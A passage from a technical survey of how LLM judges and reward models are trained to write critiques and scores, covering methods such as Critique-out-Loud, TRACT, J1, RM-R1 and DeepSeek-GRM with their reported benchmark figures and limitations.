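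To train the judge on these pairs, Wang and colleagues selected 20,582 instructions that called for reasoning. The instructions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each pair, they put the two responses in random order and sampled 15 judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict. They kept one judgment with the correct verdict, chosen at random, and dropped the pair if there were none. They also balanced the data so that the first and second responses won equally often. They trained Llama 3 70B on the result, used the trained model to produce the next round of judgments, and repeated the process, starting again from the original Llama model each time.

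Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and to 88.3% after five. The same process with human preference labels reached 87.0%. Accuracy on the hard chat questions rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though all the training instructions came from the reasoning category. One likely cause of this difference is that many of RewardBench's hard chat pairs have the same design as the training pairs, in which the rejected response answers a similar but different instruction.

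The judge gained 13 points on RewardBench but less on other benchmarks. Its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, its average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. The method clearly helps, but the RewardBench gain overstates how much closer the judge came to human preferences.

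In one ablation, Wang and colleagues asked the model directly for a bad answer to the original instruction instead of using the modified-instruction method. RewardBench accuracy after training was lower, at 80.7% compared with 83.8%, probably because deliberately bad answers contain mistakes that are too easy to spot.

A simpler way to get a worse response in mathematics is to sample several solutions and use one whose final answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues tried this with school mathematics problems and raised RewardBench reasoning accuracy from 78.5% to 83.0%. About 5,000 of the 22,000 training pairs in *J1* have rejected responses of this kind.

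The method trains the judge without a stronger teacher, but it hardly checks the reasoning. Lucky guesses pass the filter even more easily than they did when Zhang and colleagues reconstructed reasons from human scores, because there are only two possible verdicts. The filter mainly removes pairs the model consistently gets wrong, including some where the "worse" response was fine. Wang and colleagues measured only verdicts, so it is unclear whether five rounds of training made the stated reasons more accurate or just more likely to precede the right answer.

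### Learning one evaluator's standards from limited data

Sometimes the goal is to reproduce one evaluator's standards, such as a particular teacher's marking, and that evaluator has graded only a limited number of answers. Seraj, Mohajeri and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Alignment with Less*, tried to get more out of such a set. Each of their records contains a question, a response, and the evaluator's critique and score. Their full procedure has four steps:

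1. Convert each of the evaluator's critiques into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar critiques into clusters. Sample from every cluster so that each score appears about equally often overall.
2. Show a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the question, the response and the evaluator's critique as a hint. Have it write several critiques with scores, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.4. A higher temperature makes the output more varied.
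3. Put the critiques whose score matches the evaluator's into a "chosen" pool, and the others into a "rejected" pool.
4. Pair chosen and rejected critiques of the same response, and train the small model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected text.

They compared this with a simple baseline that uses the evaluator's own critique as the chosen text and the small model's unaided critique as the rejected text. They also tested a version without the first step. The table gives the number of training records and the correlation with the evaluator's scores on two tasks.

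| Training | Mathematical reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Baseline | 2,000 records, 0.54 | 2,400 records, 0.36 |
| Varied critiques | 4,900 records, 0.63 | 6,700 records, 0.43 |
| Varied critiques after selection | 2,300 records, 0.57 | 2,200 records, 0.43 |

Writing varied critiques raised the correlation by 0.09 on mathematics and 0.07 on truthfulness. Selecting records first made sense for truthfulness, where high scores dominated the original data. With a third as many records, the correlation was the same and the judge's rankings of the responses matched better. On mathematics, where the scores were already well spread, selection lost most of the gain in correlation, and Kendall's tau was slightly worse than the baseline, at 0.48 against 0.51.

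The study is weaker evidence about personal standards than its title suggests. The evaluator, GPT-4, supplied at least 2,000 judgments for each task, far more than most teachers could. A person's marking is also less uniform than a model's. Seraj and colleagues say their training also brought the judge closer to human evaluators, but they report correlations only with GPT-4.

They didn't assess the critiques either, so a loose paraphrase of the evaluator's critique would enter the chosen pool if it ended with the right score.

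### Whether the critiques themselves improve

None of the ablations described here tested whether augmentation made critiques more accurate or useful. The *JudgeLM* results can't answer this question even indirectly, because the model writes its scores before its reasons. Users can leave out the reasons, which cuts the time to judge 5,000 pairs from 50 minutes to 3.

Ke and colleagues had annotators compare critiques for 200 instructions and choose the better one, judging correctness first, then readability, then whether the explanation fitted the score. The 66-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4 and much better than ChatGPT, while the 6- and 12-billion-parameter versions wrote clearly worse explanations. Yet with reference answers, all three sizes ranked eight chatbots in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.99. A small model can apparently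 learn to score from augmented data without learning to explain its scores equally well.

They also tested whether critiques help a model improve its answers. ChatGPT revised its own responses using critiques from different models, and GPT-4 graded the results. The average score was 6.37 before revision. It rose to 6.53 with critiques from the 66-billion-parameter model and to 6.45 with GPT-4's, but fell to 6.26 with ChatGPT's own. The differences are small, and GPT-4 had also supplied training data for the 66-billion-parameter model. The test doesn't show whether augmentation caused the improvement, because they didn't repeat the revisions with critiques from a judge trained without converted records.

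The average also hides a serious failure on logical reasoning, where critiques from the 66-billion-parameter model lowered the score from 5.35 to 4.48 and GPT-4's lowered it to 4.35. Ke and colleagues read through the failures and found that their model had written misleading critiques of the reasoning in ChatGPT's answers.

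## How a written critique becomes a numerical score

A judge that only compares two responses can end its critique with "Winner: 2", but many uses need a number. A developer choosing the best of 16 drafts needs scores that rarely tie, and reinforcement learning works better when a slightly better response earns a slightly higher reward. Methods for turning a critique into a number differ mainly in what reads the critique and how much of the judge's uncertainty the score preserves.

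### Writing the score as text

In the simplest design, which is still in use, the judge writes its critique and then a digit. *Sailing by the Stars* lists DeepSeek-GRM (2025) among the judges that can score in several formats; this judge also writes out the principles behind its scores. Some recent work uses no numbers. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, compares seven judges that all write a brief critique followed by the letter A or B.

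Before a judge prints a digit, it assigns a probability to every possible score. There are two ways to turn those probabilities into one number. With x for the prompt, y for the response, c for the critique and s for a score, they are:

most likely score = the s with the highest P(s | x, y, c)

expected score = Σₛ s · P(s | x, y, c)

Suppose the judge assigns response A a probability of 0.6 for a score of 7 and 0.4 for a score of 8. It assigns response B a probability of 0.6 for a score of 7 and 0.4 for a score of 6. The two responses tie if we use the most likely score, which is 7 for both. If we use the expected score, A is ahead by 7.4 to 6.6.

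Ties can greatly lower a judge's measured accuracy if they count as failures. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) asked Command R+ (103 billion parameters) to score answers to RewardBench's reasoning prompts from 0 to 10 without writing a critique. It gave the better answer a higher score in only 6.7% of pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model probably gave both answers the same score in most pairs, which counted as failures.

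Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write critiques and scores, then measured how well its printed and expected scores correlated with reference scores on four benchmarks. With the same training, the average correlation was 0.521 for printed scores and 0.617 for expected scores. Some of the gain may be due to less noise, because a model that prints its score may draw it partly at random.

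The expected score is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it. For the same Mistral model before any training as a judge, and without a critique, the expected score had a correlation of only 0.247. A developer also needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. An expected score of 3 can mean that the judge puts nearly all the probability on 3 or that it splits the probability between 1 and 5. In the second case, a critique that supports a 5 would appear with a score of 3.

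### Reading the critique with a separate output layer

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) adds a scalar reward model's scoring layer to a language model and keeps the layer that predicts words. The model first uses the word-predicting layer to write a critique of the response. It then processes the prompt, the response and the critique, and the scoring layer outputs a number such as 0.379.

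Training uses a joint loss, which adds a loss for the scores to a loss for the critiques:

L = L_score + λ · L_critique

L_score = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻))

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses, c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques, and r is the number from the scoring layer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into the Bradley–Terry probability. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. L_critique is the usual next-token loss, summed over both critiques, and λ sets its weight. Ankner and colleagues kept the critique loss during this stage so that the model wouldn't lose its ability to write critiques while learning to score.

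They compared the critique-writing reward models with ordinary ones built from the same Llama 3 base models. On RewardBench, the critique-writing models were more accurate by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The responses picked by the critique-writing models beat a fixed opponent more often than those picked by the ordinary models, by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger.

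Some of these gains may come from training on critiques rather than from writing one before scoring. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, wrote the critiques for the first stage of training, and the ordinary reward models never saw them. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train a model on the critiques and then have it score without writing one. The ArenaHard result has another weakness, because the same 405B model also labelled the training pairs and picked the winners on that benchmark.

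The design weakens the link between the written reasons and the score. Unlike a printed "2 out of 10", the scoring layer's 0.379 has no stated scale to give it meaning. The scoring layer also receives the response itself, so the score can be computed without relying on the critique.

### The mismatch between a teacher's critiques and the judge's own

Ankner and colleagues first trained their model to imitate the 405B model's critiques. They then had it write new critiques for all the training responses, and trained the scoring layer on these instead of the 405B model's critiques.

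In the lamp example, the teacher's critique of "Forty euros again" correctly calculates 37.50, and most of the teacher's other sums are also correct. A scoring layer trained on such critiques learns to rely on them. In use, it receives critiques from a weaker model, which may write that "the cut and the rise cancel, so the answer is correct". Because the scoring layer saw few confidently wrong critiques in training, it gives the response a high score. If it is trained on the weaker model's own critiques instead, it sees such errors alongside the correct labels and can learn when to discount them.

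When Ankner and colleagues trained the scoring layer on the teacher's critiques instead, RewardBench accuracy dropped by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. The smaller model lost more than it had gained from critiques, ending up about a point below the reward model that wrote none. On ArenaHard, drops of 3.31 and 1.56 points put both sizes behind the ordinary reward models. A critique can therefore make a score worse if the judge learned to score from better critiques than it can write.

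Chiang and colleagues measured how much less accurately a judge scores when it reads its own critiques instead of the ones it was trained on. They trained a judge on the GPT-4 critiques used to train Prometheus, then had it score the training responses again. On a five-point scale, its typical error (root mean square) was 0.12 when it read GPT-4's critiques and 0.63 when it read its own. They then had this judge write a critique for every training response, discarded its scores, and paired the critiques with the original reference scores. A new judge trained on that data had an error of 0.45 whether it read the critiques in its training data or its own.

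They attribute the gap to a difference in style and content between the two sets of critiques. At least part of it has a simpler explanation. GPT-4 wrote the Prometheus critiques to justify a score it already had, so the critiques almost state the score. A judge trained on them learns to extract a score from the critique, but in use it has to decide the score itself. Training the judge on its own critiques would help under either explanation.

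*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter reward model to judge answers about images and videos. Human annotators ranked the responses and gave short reasons, which GPT-4o expanded into fuller critiques. The model learns to write critiques and to score responses together, with equal weight on each in the loss. The scoring layer trains on the GPT-4o critiques throughout, rather than on the model's own, because the model writes poor critiques early in training.

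Zhang, Yu and colleagues mainly measure the share of test items for which the model orders every pair of responses correctly, which is a strict standard. Without critiques, the share was about 50%. Training on the annotators' short reasons raised it by about 5%, and training on the expanded versions raised it by 17%, though they don't say whether these are percentage points. So critiques helped here despite the mismatch, but the test has only 170 pairs, and the researchers didn't try retraining the scoring layer on the model's own critiques.

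When the researchers gave the model human critiques at test time, it scored about 90%. They conclude that the quality of the critique matters most. That is probably right, but the annotators wrote those critiques to explain the same rankings that serve as the correct answers, so some of the 90% comes from the model getting the answer from the critique.

### Filtering critiques and shifting the weight of the loss

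In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built their system, Critic-RM, from Llama 3.1 70B without a teacher model. The model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. They keep a pair of responses only if the chosen one has the higher average score. To improve the remaining critiques, the model either summarises each response's ten critiques into new ones or rates them so that only the best two are kept.

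They also found that the two parts of the joint loss need different amounts of training. A model writes better critiques after going over many varied examples, but its scoring layer starts to memorise the preference pairs if it sees them more than once. They therefore change the weights over time:

L = λ(t) · L_critique + (1 − λ(t)) · L_score

In the first pass through the data, the weight λ(t) is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass, λ(t) falls steadily to 0.1 as training shifts to scoring. Keeping the weight constant, or training the model to score first, gave worse results.

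Yu and colleagues also rebuilt the older designs on the same base model and preference pairs, so theirs is the most useful comparison of these methods. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Critiques supplied by another model | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
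| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, best-rated critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

Critique-out-Loud gains only 1.2 points over a model without critiques here, compared with 5.84 in the original experiment. One plausible reason is that Yu and colleagues began with a model that developers had already trained to follow instructions, which left critiques less to add. Critic-RM gains 3.2 to 4.1 points. (The abstract's "3.7%–7.3%" is a range of relative improvements, and its upper end comes from a comparison with an untrained 405B judge.)

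More than half of Critic-RM's gain comes from safety, where accuracy rises by over 10 points. Accuracy rises by 0.9 or 2.6 points on reasoning, where one would most expect working through the answer to help. Part of the overall gain may also come from the filter, because it removes pairs with doubtful preference labels as well as bad critiques.

The advantage also appeared on other kinds of data. On CrossEval, which includes tasks that combine two skills such as coding and tool use, accuracy was 70.1% without critiques, 72.0% for Critique-out-Loud, and 73.0% and 74.7% for the two versions of Critic-RM. Critic-RM's critiques were also useful as feedback. When a small Llama model used them to revise its answers to reasoning problems, 74% of the revised answers were correct, compared with 67% when it used critiques from the untrained 70B model.

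### Feeding another model's critiques to a reward model

Ye and colleagues use a separate language model, the critic, to write a short critique of each response. They append the critique to the response, and a scalar reward model, which cannot write text itself, scores the combined text. The loss is L_score above with an added margin that requires a larger score gap when annotators had a strong preference. The same critic writes the critiques for training and for use, so there is no mismatch between the two.

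They trained reward models on 5,000 human preference pairs, with critiques from six different critics. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 was 54.5% accurate on RewardBench's reasoning pairs without critiques and 75.0% accurate with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. With critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the weakest critic, its accuracy was 43.1%, which is below chance. The model evidently didn't learn to ignore useless critiques in its 155 training steps, though in principle a reward model could.

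The benefit also depends on the reward model. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a large number of human preferences. Without critiques, it judged 90.3% of the reasoning pairs correctly. Critiques from each of the six critics lowered that figure, to between 72.8% and 87.9%. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered it to 87.1%, but raised accuracy on the hard chat pairs from 73.9% to 82.5%.

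Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs, because a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques outscored one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. This estimate overstates the benefit of critiques, because the small reward models were extremely weak to begin with (the LLaMA one got only 20% of the easy chat pairs right) and GPT-4 Turbo also critiques every response in the test, so its knowledge goes into each score. With critiques from Command R+, the advantage had nearly disappeared by 200,000 training pairs.

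The practical drawback is that a developer has to run the critic on every response the reward model scores. In reinforcement learning, which may involve millions of responses, this takes a lot of compute with a large critic and is counterproductive with a small one.

### Using the probability of "yes"

For questions with a right answer, a judge can do without a scale. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. A judge can give that answer immediately or after checking the solution step by step:

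score without a critique = P(Yes | x, y)

score with a critique = P(Yes | x, y, c)

The model needs no new output layer to produce a score, because the verdict is an ordinary word. Its training can also include correct solutions, through an added loss term weighted by λ, in the hope that learning to solve problems helps it check solutions.

In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution being judged overlooks the word "each" and calculates 80% of $10. An ordinary verifier, which outputs a number directly, gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The critique-writing judge found the mistake, calculated the correct total of $16, and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

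The main test was to choose the best of several solutions to each problem. With the critique-writing judge, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%, and the share of competition problems, which are harder than anything the judge had trained on, rose from 28% to 44.6%. The starting figures are for the solver with no judge, so these gains don't show what the critiques added. A judge that answers immediately is the relevant comparison. It already beat ordinary verifiers, and critiques improved the results further, to nearly those of a perfect judge on two word-manipulation tasks. But the judge with critiques averaged 32 critiques for each solution, so it also used far more computation.

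The judge was trained on critiques from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was given a correct solution that the judge doesn't get. The judge may therefore learn to state results it can't derive, which is also a risk with the converted critiques of Ke and colleagues.

The probability a judge gives to "Yes" measures how sure it is that the response is correct, not how good the response is. Whether an essay is correct has no yes-or-no answer. Even in mathematics, a solution with one slip in the last line should score close to 0, as should one that is nonsense throughout, although the first is much better. A critique makes this problem worse, because once the judge has written that the correct price is 37.50 and the response says 40, it will probably give "Yes" almost no probability.

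Later work still uses the judge's probability to compute the score, but doesn't always have the judge write a critique. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a judge without written rationales and uses its confidence as the reward for reinforcement learning in a range of subjects. The judge checks each response against a reference answer.

### Penalising the distance between scores

The usual training loss treats scores as unrelated words. Suppose the correct score is 1, and two judges each give it a probability of 0.6. The first judge puts the remaining 0.4 on a score of 2, and the second puts it on a score of 5. Both have a loss of 0.51, although the second judge is much further off.

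Chiang and colleagues add a term for the distance between the expected score and the correct score s*:

L = λ · (Σₛ s · P(s | x, y, c) − s*)² − log P(c, s* | x, y)

In the example, the expected scores are 1.4 and 2.6, so the squared distances are 0.16 and 2.56. The second half of the formula is the ordinary loss for the critique and the score, which turned out to be necessary. A judge trained with the ordinary loss first and then with the distance term alone wrote very long critiques and often never reached a score.

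The full method, TRACT, combines this loss with the two rounds of training described above, so that the final judge learns from critiques it might have written itself. The table compares TRACT with simpler judges built on the same Mistral model and trained on the same 100,000 responses. The figures are average correlations with the reference scores on four benchmarks.

| Training and scoring | No critique | With a critique |
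|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, printed score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Distance loss, expected score | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Critiques help in both rows, but changing the loss and how the score is read helps more. A judge that writes no critique and uses the expected score (0.623) does better than one that writes a critique and prints its score (0.557). It also does better than Prometheus 2 (0.591), which writes critiques and had additional training data. With the better loss, the critique adds only 0.027, and most of that comes from one benchmark, MT-Bench, where the correlation rises from 0.483 to 0.555.

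Even that small gain depends on which critiques the judge trains on. When the judge was trained with the distance loss on GPT-4's critiques, but without the second round, the correlation was 0.556, well below that of the judge without critiques.

As a side effect, squared distance rewards caution. A judge that can't tell whether a response deserves a 1 or a 5 does best by predicting 3, even though neither reading supports that score. The loss also needs numerical reference scores, so it doesn't apply directly to data that records only which of two responses people preferred.

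The more recent *REAL* (2026) keeps the idea but trains the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge tries out different critiques and gets a higher reward when its score is closer to the reference. The experiments cover models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* treats scoring that requires close analysis of a text, with few labelled examples to learn from, as a separate problem from simpler predictions such as rating the sentiment of a review.

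### Averaging over several critiques

A judge that writes two critiques of the same response may notice an error in one and miss it in the other. Averaging reduces the effect of such luck. The judge writes m different critiques, gets a score from each, and takes the mean:

average score = (1/m) · Σᵢ r(x, y, cᵢ)

The same formula works with an expected score or the probability of "Yes" in place of r. It works particularly well with the probability of "Yes". If each critique pushes that probability close to 0 or 1, the average over 32 critiques is close to the share in which the judge found the answer correct, which is a much finer score than a single critique gives.

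The cost rises in proportion to m. Choosing the best of 16 drafts with 32 critiques each takes 512 critiques. The measured gains are small by comparison:

- Ankner and colleagues averaged up to 16 critiques. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Other categories didn't improve, and neither did the choice of responses on ArenaHard.
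- Yu and colleagues averaged 32. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose by 0.9 points for Critic-RM with summarised critiques, 0.5 for Critic-RM with the best-rated ones, and 0.9 for their version of Critique-out-Loud. The gains were mainly in reasoning and safety, while ordinary chat stayed level or got slightly worse.
- Zhang, Yu and colleagues found no significant gain for their image and video judge.
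- Chiang and colleagues found that averaging helped judges that print their scores but made almost no difference to TRACT. TRACT with one critique still beat a judge trained on the same data with the ordinary loss, even when that judge averaged several.

The last result suggests that much of the noise that averaging removes comes from printing a single score. Using the expected score removes this noise with almost no extra computation. The remaining variation comes from disagreement between critiques, and averaging helps with that only if the judge is right more often than not. If the judge writes in 28 of 32 critiques that a 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel out, averaging makes the wrong score more stable.

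Ankner and colleagues sorted the reasoning pairs by length, counting each sentence in a response as one step. Extra critiques steadily improved the smaller model's accuracy on responses of one or two steps, but on longer ones accuracy began to fall after eight critiques. A judge is most likely to miss an error in a long solution, which is also where a developer would most want the extra critiques to help.

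## Training judges on whether their verdicts are correct

A judge that only copies a teacher's critiques gets no direct signal about whether its own verdicts are right. Another method trains the judge on whether verdicts are correct. The judge or a teacher model writes several critiques of the same item, each ending in a verdict. A program compares each verdict with the known label, and training makes the judge more likely to write the critiques that ended in correct verdicts. Any dataset with trustworthy labels works, because nobody has to write example critiques.

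*Self-Taught Evaluators* trained its judge to imitate only the judgments whose verdicts matched the labels. Most later methods also learn from the incorrect ones.

### Preferring judgments that end correctly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of texts. Here y⁺ is a critique that ends in the right verdict, and y⁻ is a critique of the same item that ends in the wrong one. The loss compares the judge in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π₀:

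L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

The function σ is the same one used in the loss for scalar reward models. A smaller β lets the judge move further from the frozen copy. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. With a β of 0.1, if training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the loss falls to 0.63.

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) describes a judge called Con-J that learns this way. Its developers sample some judgments freely and others with a hint in the prompt, presumably because a model that gives the same verdict every time yields no pair to train on. A judgment that names no winner can also serve as y⁻. The developers also add the usual next-token loss on the correct judgments. *J1* lists Self-Rationalization (2024) as another method that applies DPO to pairs of reasoning texts.

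Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, used 680,000 pairs to train the SFR judges, which have 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 20 judgments of each item, and the researchers built three kinds of pair:

- Critique pairs (70% of the data) set a critique with the right verdict against one with the wrong verdict.
- Verdict-only pairs (15%) are critique pairs with the critiques cut out and a prompt that asks only for the verdict.
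- Deduction pairs (15%) reverse the task. The judge reads a correct evaluation and has to reconstruct the response it describes. The real response is y⁺, and a weaker model's attempt is y⁻.

As in imitation training, a long critique can outweigh the few tokens of the verdict. The verdict-only pairs are meant to prevent this. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter judge's average performance on seven pairwise judging benchmarks.

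| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Imitating correct judgments only | 73.2% |
| Full method without verdict-only pairs | 76.3% |
| Full method without deduction pairs | 80.3% |
| Full method | 80.9% |

Learning from wrong judgments as well as right ones clearly helps. So does training on verdict-only pairs. Removing these pairs lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, even though the judge writes a critique before every verdict in this test. Wang and colleagues don't report a run without the critique pairs, so we can't tell from the ablation how much of the accuracy depends on them.

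The judge also seems to learn less from wrong judgments whose errors are obvious. In an earlier version, the wrong judgments (y⁻) came either from the 70B model that wrote the correct ones (y⁺) or from a much weaker 8B model. With the 8B model's judgments, accuracy was 1.3 points lower, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses changed order fell from 85.9% to 80.7%.

The choice of baseline can make a method look far better than it is. The untrained 8B model scored 53.2% with RewardBench's default prompt and 71.2% with the researchers' own prompt, so the better prompt raised the score more than training did. The researchers used the higher score as their baseline. The 70B judge gained less, from 80.8% to 84.3%, but it had no stronger teacher model. Wang and colleagues report 75.5% for Con-J, which has 7 billion parameters. That is close to GPT-4o's 76.8%, but they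 give no score for the model Con-J started from.

They also had GPT-4 split critiques into simple statements and check each one. It accepted 83% of the statements from the 8B judge and 93% from the 70B judge, compared with 76% for Auto-J and 83% for critiques written by people. They didn't run this check on the untrained models, so the accuracy may not come from the training.

### Reinforcement learning with groups of judgments

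DPO usually trains on judgments collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps writing new judgments during training, so it learns from the mistakes it currently makes. The judges below that are trained this way use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several judgments of the same item.

Take the lamp question again, with "Forty euros again" as response 1 and "37.50" as response 2. The judge writes a group of four judgments:

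1. It works out that 30 euros plus a quarter is 37.50, and picks response 2.
2. It says that response 2 looks more precise, and picks response 2.
3. It says that the cut and the rise cancel, and picks response 1.
4. It praises the explanation in response 1, and picks response 1.

A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

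The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The two judgments that picked response 2 each get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the two that picked response 1 each get −1. Training raises the probability of every token in the judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in those with a negative advantage. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the changes moderate.

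If only one judgment in four is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a correct judgment counts for more when it is rare. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the item.

The remark about precision earns exactly as much as the calculation. GRPO has no information about the critique except where it ended.

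Under the standard formula, giving wrong verdicts a reward of −1 instead of 0 should change nothing, because the mean and standard deviation shift to match and the advantages stay at +1 and −1. *J1* reports that with the −1, the judge's score rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that tests detailed instructions. If the training used the standard formula, most of these changes are probably chance variation between runs. In that case, differences of a few points between judges on benchmarks this small are weak evidence that one method is better.

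### Rewarding both orders and training on separate scores

Meta trained its J1 judges with GRPO on constructed pairs of responses. The judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses, using about 500 tokens per judgment.

One version rewards the judge only if it picks the correct response in both orders of presentation. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that a program can check, this raised the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter judge judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order barely changed (59.2% against 58.4%).

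A pointwise version scores each response from 0 to 10 and is rewarded if it gives the better one the higher score. Training it requires only a label for which response is better, not human scores. The 8B pointwise judge ordered 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs correctly, compared with 43.9% for the pairwise judge. Much of that advantage comes from the format, since the untrained model got 42.9% pointwise and 30.2% pairwise. At 70B, the gap between the trained judges narrows to 3.8 points (65.0% pointwise, 61.2% pairwise), and on JudgeBench it disappears.

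### Writing criteria before the critique

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* groups RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM together as judges that generate their own evaluation criteria.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that first classifies each task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and compares the responses against it. For reasoning tasks, which include mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself before evaluating the responses. The judge is first trained to imitate about 8,700 examples in which a stronger model, such as o3, explains why the response labelled as preferred is better, and is then trained with GRPO.

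Chen and colleagues tested each part of the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on RewardBench was 85.8% before training and 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Asking for rubrics raised it to 90.1%, sorting the tasks to 90.8%, and the initial imitation training to 91.4%. They call reinforcement learning alone insufficient, but it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. It also lowered accuracy on easy chat pairs from 95.8% to 92.5%, though the full method recovered nearly all of that loss.

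One example in the RM-R1 paper compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained only with reinforcement learning praised the longer list of symptoms as comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, objected to some of the listed symptoms and chose the other answer, which was labelled as better. However, one symptom it rejected was vision loss, and sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. Even a critique chosen to showcase the model therefore contains a doubtful reason, which the reward would not have penalised.

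*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built from Gemma 2 27B. It writes principles suited to the request, then critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. During GRPO training, the reward is +1 if the judge gives the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. When there is only one response, the judge's score must match the label exactly to get the +1.

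The judge first learns by imitating example judgments. To build the examples, Liu and colleagues sample several judgments of each item, then discard the wrong ones and any item on which every judgment was right. For some items, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. They noticed that critiques written with the hint sometimes skipped the steps needed to reach the answer, especially on reasoning tasks. RM-R1's imitation examples may have the same flaw, since they were also written with access to the correct answer.

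DeepSeek-GRM is designed to sample several judgments of the same responses and add up the scores. Each judgment can use different principles. A separate scalar model, the meta reward model, learns to predict which judgments are correct, and only the half it rates highest count toward the total.

The table shows average results over four benchmarks. All these judges start from Gemma 2 27B. For the first three rows, Liu and colleagues trained their own versions of older designs on compatible data.

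| Judge | Overall |
|---|---|
| Ordinary critique-writing judge | 67.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 68.6 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM after the first stage | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples with the meta reward model | 72.8 |

Reinforcement learning adds 1.1 points here, less than the extra samples and the meta reward model add together. Its benefit partly depends on those samples. With one random sample per item, reinforcement learning made almost no difference (67.9 against 67.8), but with eight samples it added 1.3 points. The principles matter more, and without them the score falls to 67.5.

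On PPE Correctness, the scalar reward model scored 66.7%, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, or 63.2% with extra sampling. Written critiques ought to help most on questions with checkable answers like these, so the result casts some doubt on the method.

### Filtering judgments and separating the verdicts

CompassJudger-2 uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning but not GRPO. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write eight judgments per item, covering the user's needs, the strengths and weaknesses of each response, and a verdict. They kept the correct ones and trained smaller Qwen models to imitate them, with a margin loss on the verdict token alone:

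L_margin = max(0, γ − log P(correct verdict) + log P(wrong verdict))

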